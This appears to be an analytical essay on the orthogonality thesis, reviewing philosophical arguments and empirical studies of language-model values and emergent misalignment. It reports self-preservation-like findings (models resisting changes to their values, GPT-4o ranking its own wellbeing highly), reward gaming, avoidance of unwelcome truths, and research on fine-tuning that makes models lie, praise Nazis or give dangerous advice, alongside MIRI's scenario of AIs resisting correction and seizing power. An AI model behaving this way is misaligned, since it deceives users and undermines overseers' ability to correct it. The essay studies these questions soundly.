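Arbital has a better argument that an agent could pursue as an end what others pursue as a means. If aliens paid a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. Since the calculation is manageable, there could also be an agent that does it simply because it wants paperclips. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument with microscopic titanium cubes. For every mind that could work out how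 to produce the cubes for pay, there is another possible mind in which those calculations directly control what it does. Unlike the hostage, this agent has no deeper goal that could diverge from making cubes. The argument assumes that the calculations would work as well in the new mind as in the old one, which someone who thinks that intelligence and values are bound together will question.

Armstrong also suggests that designers could combine two agents into one program that negotiates a joint goal, or build an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate another agent, even after that agent is dead. He concludes that people could "nearly certainly" give a human-level AI any goal that humans can understand. That seems too confident, because the methods that go furthest beyond human motives are also the most speculative.

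### Would superintelligences end up with the same goals?

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superintelligences. People would have to create a superintelligence by some process, such as letting an AI repeatedly improve itself, and that process might not be able to produce every goal. The weaker version of this worry, which he calls Incompleteness, is that no superintelligence designed by people could have certain whole classes of goals. Convergence is the much stronger claim that all such machines would have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would refute the thesis for machines that people could build, but it wouldn't show that those machines would be good.

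Arbital reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant chance that powerful AIs can stably hold only certain goals, possibly excluding human-friendly ones. One reason might be that designers can properly supervise only goals about an AI's own sensory data.

Armstrong argues that Convergence sounds plausible mainly because of its phrasing. "All rational beings would follow the same morality" seems reasonable, but "all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" seems ridiculous. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

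Armstrong's main argument is that the designers of a superintelligence would want it to share their goals, so if they suspected that its goals would drift towards morality, they would try to stop the drift. Designers with immoral goals would program it not to care about morality. An AI improving itself would also try to prevent such drift, for the reasons behind goal stability. For Convergence to be true, these efforts would have to fail for the vast majority of goals, even when the designers knew about the danger. If designers often fail to give machines the goals they intend, one might expect the machines' goals to vary more, not less.

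A commenter on the draft objected that a machine might need "philosophical ability" to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that the same ability might reliably lead it to one particular goal. Armstrong granted that nobody knows enough to rule this out, but said nobody knows enough to call it likely either. He was trying to show that it was very unlikely, not impossible. The commenter thought "very unlikely" was still too strong, and has a point, because designers can't easily block a change that comes with an ability their machine needs.

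Armstrong gives a partial answer in a footnote, where he suggests that designers could keep every AI below the critical level and link many of them into one highly capable system.

### The Oracle argument

Armstrong also argues from an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. If people can build one, they can attach it to a human-level AI with goal G. Suppose that this AI wants paperclips, has thought of three plans, and asks the Oracle what each would lead to. The numbers here are invented:

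| Plan | Paperclips made | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the present factory at full capacity | 2 million | 0 |
| Build a second factory | 5 million | 0 |
| Defraud a town of its steel | 9 million | 3,000 |

The AI looks only at the paperclips and picks the fraud. A kinder AI could get the same predictions from the same Oracle, look at both columns and build the second factory. Armstrong counts the AI and its Oracle together as a superintelligence with goal G, so he thinks anyone who denies the thesis has to say that nobody can build an Oracle.

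In this example, the pair can do no better than the best plan the human-level AI thinks of. To get superhuman plans, the AI would have to ask the Oracle to find them, and the Oracle would then be doing much of what an agent does. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded) says in *The Problem* that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing goals. If that is right, a sufficiently capable Oracle may have goals of its own. Somebody who believes in Convergence will expect those goals to be good and the Oracle to refuse to help with the fraud.

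The argument assumes that a machine's predictive skill doesn't depend on its goals, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong replies that every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and that Convergence implies it would lose this general skill if its goals changed. This doesn't prove that Oracles are possible, but it does require his opponents to explain why the skill would be lost. It is hard to see why not caring about people would make a machine worse at predicting a steel mill's output.

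Armstrong similarly argues that a large committee of human-level AIs could supervise a superintelligence and keep it working towards the goal G, unless it could always trick them.

### Possible or likely?

A critic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum objects mainly to how readers interpret these arguments. The critic argues that Bostrom and Armstrong show only that intelligent agents with bad goals are possible, while their wording suggests that such agents are likely. When Armstrong writes that intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals, he could mean that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but readers could easily think he means that a highly intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as another. The critic adds that Armstrong rebuts only an extreme form of convergence, in which all superintelligences share a few goals, and that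 most of them might still be friendly, perhaps because nearly all developers want them to be.

The critic ran two small polls on how people understood the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 respondents thought it implied no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. The polls are weak evidence, because some respondents to the first may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", and an early comment on the second may have put people off the statistical answer. The critic estimates that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis misread it, a range too wide to be very useful.

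Armstrong was clearer about the thesis's limits than one would think from this criticism, since he says that for designers it is mainly a warning. In his draft he went further and expected that by the eve of the first AIs the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed", because people would by then know enough to expect particular goals, whether the intended ones or specific mistakes. He left that passage out of the published paper. When a commenter predicted that AI researchers would accept the thesis and say that their own approach leads to benevolent AI, Armstrong answered that the paper was a first step, aimed more at philosophers. The criticism applies better to people who cite the thesis as a reason to expect disaster.

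### A middle position

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor starts from Arbital's distinction between a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form says that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that a goal makes such an agent harder to create only to the extent that the goal itself is hard to achieve. Taylor rejects the strong form. She also rejects what she calls diagonality, the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks that as agents become more intelligent, their goals tend to change but don't all become the same.

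Some of Taylor's examples are about animals. Those without fairly complex brains tend not to be social, so they are unlikely to have the values of social animals, and those that can't do mathematics won't value its beauty. She also argues that learning can change the concepts in which an agent's goals are expressed. If a machine that wants paperclips learns much better physics, it has to decide what counts as a paperclip under the new physics, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate the old goal into the new concepts. More generally, she doubts that minds divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same.

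Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees away from diagonal, though she admits she isn't sure what question she is answering. One commenter guessed 60 degrees. She still thinks something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, so she leaves the weak thesis more or less intact. She also says her view doesn't imply that superintelligences will be good. A tendency for goals to change would support the hopeful view only if they became kinder, and her examples give little reason to expect that.

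### From possibility to expectation

People who expect superintelligence to be disastrous therefore need a further argument, as some of them acknowledge. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states that the thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to create an AI with any particular goal. Its case for pessimism rests on a separate claim, that the preferences training instils most easily are complex, weird and unintended.

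MIRI argues for this at more length. Developers don't write a modern AI's goals. They adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them wanting things such as sweet and fatty food. Those desires once led people to eat well but now lead them to junk food. MIRI expects training to produce goals that similarly approximate what developers want, but that would match it less well as the AI became more capable. By then goal stability would lead the AI to resist correction.

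MIRI adds that most possible goals would be very bad for people, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and more control. It compares humanity's position to holding a ticket in a lottery where most tickets lose. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

In this argument, the orthogonality thesis only answers the hope that an AI with bad goals would see its mistake and reform. The case that its goals would be bad to begin with depends on the claims about training. The lottery comparison gives that case little support, because developers don't draw an AI's goals at random from all the possible ones. The comparison with evolution is better, although developers, unlike evolution, can test and retrain their systems with an aim in mind. MIRI replies that tests will reveal little about a machine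 clever enough to behave well until it has a chance to seize power.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that this kind of concern has force but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, mainly because developers don't need to build AIs with long-term goals that would have to be safe even when pursued to extremes. According to *Will artificial superintelligence kill us*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would rather discuss a "practical" orthogonality thesis, about the values a superintelligence would be likely to have if it were built with modern machine learning and trained on human writing.

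## Evidence from people and from trained AI models

Bostrom and Armstrong wrote before anyone had a capable general-purpose AI to observe, so they argued mainly about agents that could exist. By observing people and trained models, we can find actual cases of high intelligence combined with particular motives and get some idea of how often they occur together. But we can observe only dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions, and a disposition need not reflect a final goal. Armstrong's informal test for a goal, whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, helps distinguish the two.

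### Clever people with very different morals

Armstrong opens his paper with scientists and mathematicians, the stereotypical clever people. Oppenheimer was on the political left and von Neumann on the right. Armstrong calls Darwin very humanitarian, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun amoral and Newton vindictive. For evil behaviour, his examples include Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme, and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber.

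Armstrong says only that these examples "hint" that intelligence has little effect on ethics. He chose them to make a point, and someone could compile the same list even if smarter people were generally much kinder. The list still shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. It is weaker evidence about final goals, because some of these men may have wanted ordinary things, such as status or their country's victory, and differed from other people mainly in what they would do to get them.

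The philosopher Peter Railton (2020) draws on evidence that points the other way, including the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. According to Dung, he suggests that learning moral values and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other. If so, moral sensitivity might be a deep feature of any generally intelligent machine, "not easily removed without serious impairment" of its other abilities. Dung takes Railton to mean that a superintelligence would be moral by default, though Railton doesn't claim that it must be.

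Dung again replies that skill at moral reasoning is not the same as caring. That seems right about skill, but Railton writes about being "responsive" to ethically relevant features, and someone who notices another person's pain and is unmoved by it is not obviously responsive. If psychopaths' cognitive deficits go with a lack of concern, the evidence bears on motives. But it is evidence about human brains, and a correlation in psychopaths doesn't show that the lack of concern causes the deficits or that a machine would have the same problem.

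### Systems that learn from reward

Machines allow a more direct test, because developers can change what they reward and keep the learning method the same. In reinforcement learning, a system tries various actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. Dung argues that this can make a system very good at earning almost any reward, as long as the reward isn't too rare to learn from. Training can work this way even when developers specify the reward badly. Some video-game agents, for example, have learned to collect rewards very competently by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended.

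According to Dung, the reward determines the system's final goal, where "goal" refers only to patterns of behaviour. But a system can learn a goal that differs from what its developers rewarded, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in a setting with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. The reward is therefore an unreliable guide to the goal, though this doesn't link skill to good goals.

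Dung leaves open whether such a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to solve many complex real-world problems, which a superintelligence would need. If only some rewards can produce broad ability, broad ability limits which goals an agent can have. He is also unsure how far his argument applies to systems that learn in other ways, because it is harder to say what final goals they have, if any. Language models, which learn mostly by predicting text, are one example.

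### What happens when a model learns to write insecure code?

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, further on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming. Each request came with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell to 47.4%.

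Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the models misbehave broadly. The team's explanation for the second result was that the answers make sense without assuming that whoever wrote them was malicious.

This result may show that similar ability can go with very different dispositions, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis. But fine-tuning might just have made the models worse at everything, including giving advice. To check this, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets that can cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data,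 and separately tested the models' knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions.

The table gives average results. A shift of 0 means the model's conduct did not change, and a shift of 1 means it became as bad as possible. The other two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Shift towards bad conduct | Change in capability | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
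| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six models stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability, and four of those six shifted clearly towards bad conduct. This is good evidence that a model's conduct can change a lot while its measured ability barely changes. The evidence is imperfect because those four models also gave fewer coherent answers, and the conduct scores exclude incoherent ones. Gemma-4-31B may be the clearest case, because its deception score shifted by 0.425 while its capability, coherence and other behaviours hardly changed.

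Larger models were not clearly more or less susceptible than smaller ones. Qwen3.8-27B barely shifted, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

### Do values come in bundles?

Betley's result can also be read as less favourable to the thesis. The team trained for one bad habit and got a generally unpleasant character, so the models' values did not vary freely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect at OpenAI when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. Inside the model they found a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave,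 and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. When a model had been trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misbehaviour.

The bundles are fairly loose, however. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical overall scores on Betley's questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Bundling is still a problem for the claim that intelligence and goals can "freely vary", at least for models trained this way. But it gives little support to the hope that intelligence brings goodness, because a capable model can acquire either a nasty bundle or a nice one.

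Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes a model's earlier training in good behaviour rather than giving it new values. He compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: the original text predictor, the well-behaved assistant its developers made from it, and that assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. He gave each version a reply in which an AI wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The well-behaved assistant assigned this reply a much lower probability than the other two versions did.

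The OpenAI results count against the simplest form of this explanation. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It wasn't broadly misaligned before the fine-tuning, but it was afterwards. If Giordani is nevertheless right, his explanation fits the orthogonality thesis quite well. The model would have got most of its ability from predicting text and its good conduct from later training, and a developer could remove the good conduct without losing that ability.

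None of these experiments shows that a model acquired a new final goal. Dubiński and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models behave well on ordinary questions and misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data. Behavior that depends so much on context does badly on Armstrong's test.

### Do capable models come to prefer the same things?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to goals. They gave 23 language models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They then tested how well each model's answers fit a single utility function. The fit was better for more capable models. These models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the chance of such a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. In answer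 to open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

More capable models also had more similar preferences, which looks a little like Armstrong's Convergence. The shared preferences were not plainly benevolent. More capable models were generally more opposed to AIs gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but they were also less willing to have their values changed, as goal stability would predict. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These two results come from a single model, so they don't show that capable models in general share its priorities.

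Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models have similar values because their training data overlaps. If so, the similarity is poor evidence that intelligence itself leads to particular values.

Later studies question how much these preferences amount to. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared them with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison only if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved. This is a strict test, since one small reversal counts as a failure. The pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were:

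| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better with time to reason, but the largest did worse than the mid-sized one in both conditions. This makes it doubtful that coherence simply grows with capability.

Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. The preferences they measured in seven models predicted further choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. AI judges that didn't know which outcome was at stake chose the work done for the preferred one 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected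 by chance. But when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to do well, the judges chose the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

If these preferences were final goals, we would expect them to affect how well the models worked. The models did worse work when told that winning would fund something harmful, so they did respond to some information about consequences. But their rankings of outcomes seem to be mostly tendencies in how they answer a certain kind of question.

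Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested something closer to real choices by having 20 models start work on the tasks they picked. As in Mazeika's study, more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models tended to avoid tedious work and to favour questions similar to what they wrote about when given a free choice. They preferred questions where they could be very helpful and avoided ones that risked harm, but they also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Avoiding such questions is hardly benevolent, because people often need to hear unwelcome truths.

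### Do language models absorb good values from human writing?

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. They learn by predicting human writing, and people mostly write things their readers will find morally acceptable, so the models absorb human values along with human knowledge. For example, a model will complete "Killing innocent people is" with words like "morally wrong". If somebody asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it won't suggest using human bodies as raw material.

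Heylighen's deeper argument is that an agent uses its values to decide what is relevant. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, and the real world has no such limit. No agent can examine every possibility, so it needs a way to ignore nearly all of them. He argues that a machine that judged everything by one fixed goal would never finish working out what was relevant to it.

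The argument shows that an intelligent agent needs a sense of relevance, but not that this sense has to be moral. Go programs, which have no moral concerns, ignore nearly every possible sequence of moves because they have learned which positions tend to win. A machine could likewise learn which facts tend to matter for making paperclips.

Human writing is also a mixed source of values. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that cause misbehaviour in fine-tuned models, then searched a million web documents for text related to them. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. By strengthening individual features, they could make well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time. So models seem to learn about bad characters from the same sort of text they learn everything else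 from, and modest further training can make them act like those characters.

Heylighen is more convincing about what language models do by default, since they usually give decent answers to ordinary questions. But he says that they have no goals of their own and take their goals from users. If he is right, neither their good nor their bad behaviour reveals much about how an agent with its own final goals would behave.

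### How serious are the known failures?

Thorstad mainly criticises a different claim, that agents with many different final goals would seek power. MIRI also relies on this claim. He accepts that training can produce unintended goals, but argues that "no extant example of goal misgeneralization comes close" to an agent that would sacrifice humanity for power, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. He adds that language models understand instructions too well to make such crude mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused on moral grounds to infect everybody with tumours to speed up the research.

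Betley's experiment weakens part of this argument, because GPT-4o is not a simple system, yet it generalised very badly from narrow training. Thorstad's main claim survives, because nasty answers that depend on a prompt's wording, and that a few hundred harmless examples can suppress, fall far short of a settled pursuit of power. GPT-4o's answer about the tumours is weak evidence in the other direction, since it shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan but not that it has a final goal of avoiding one.
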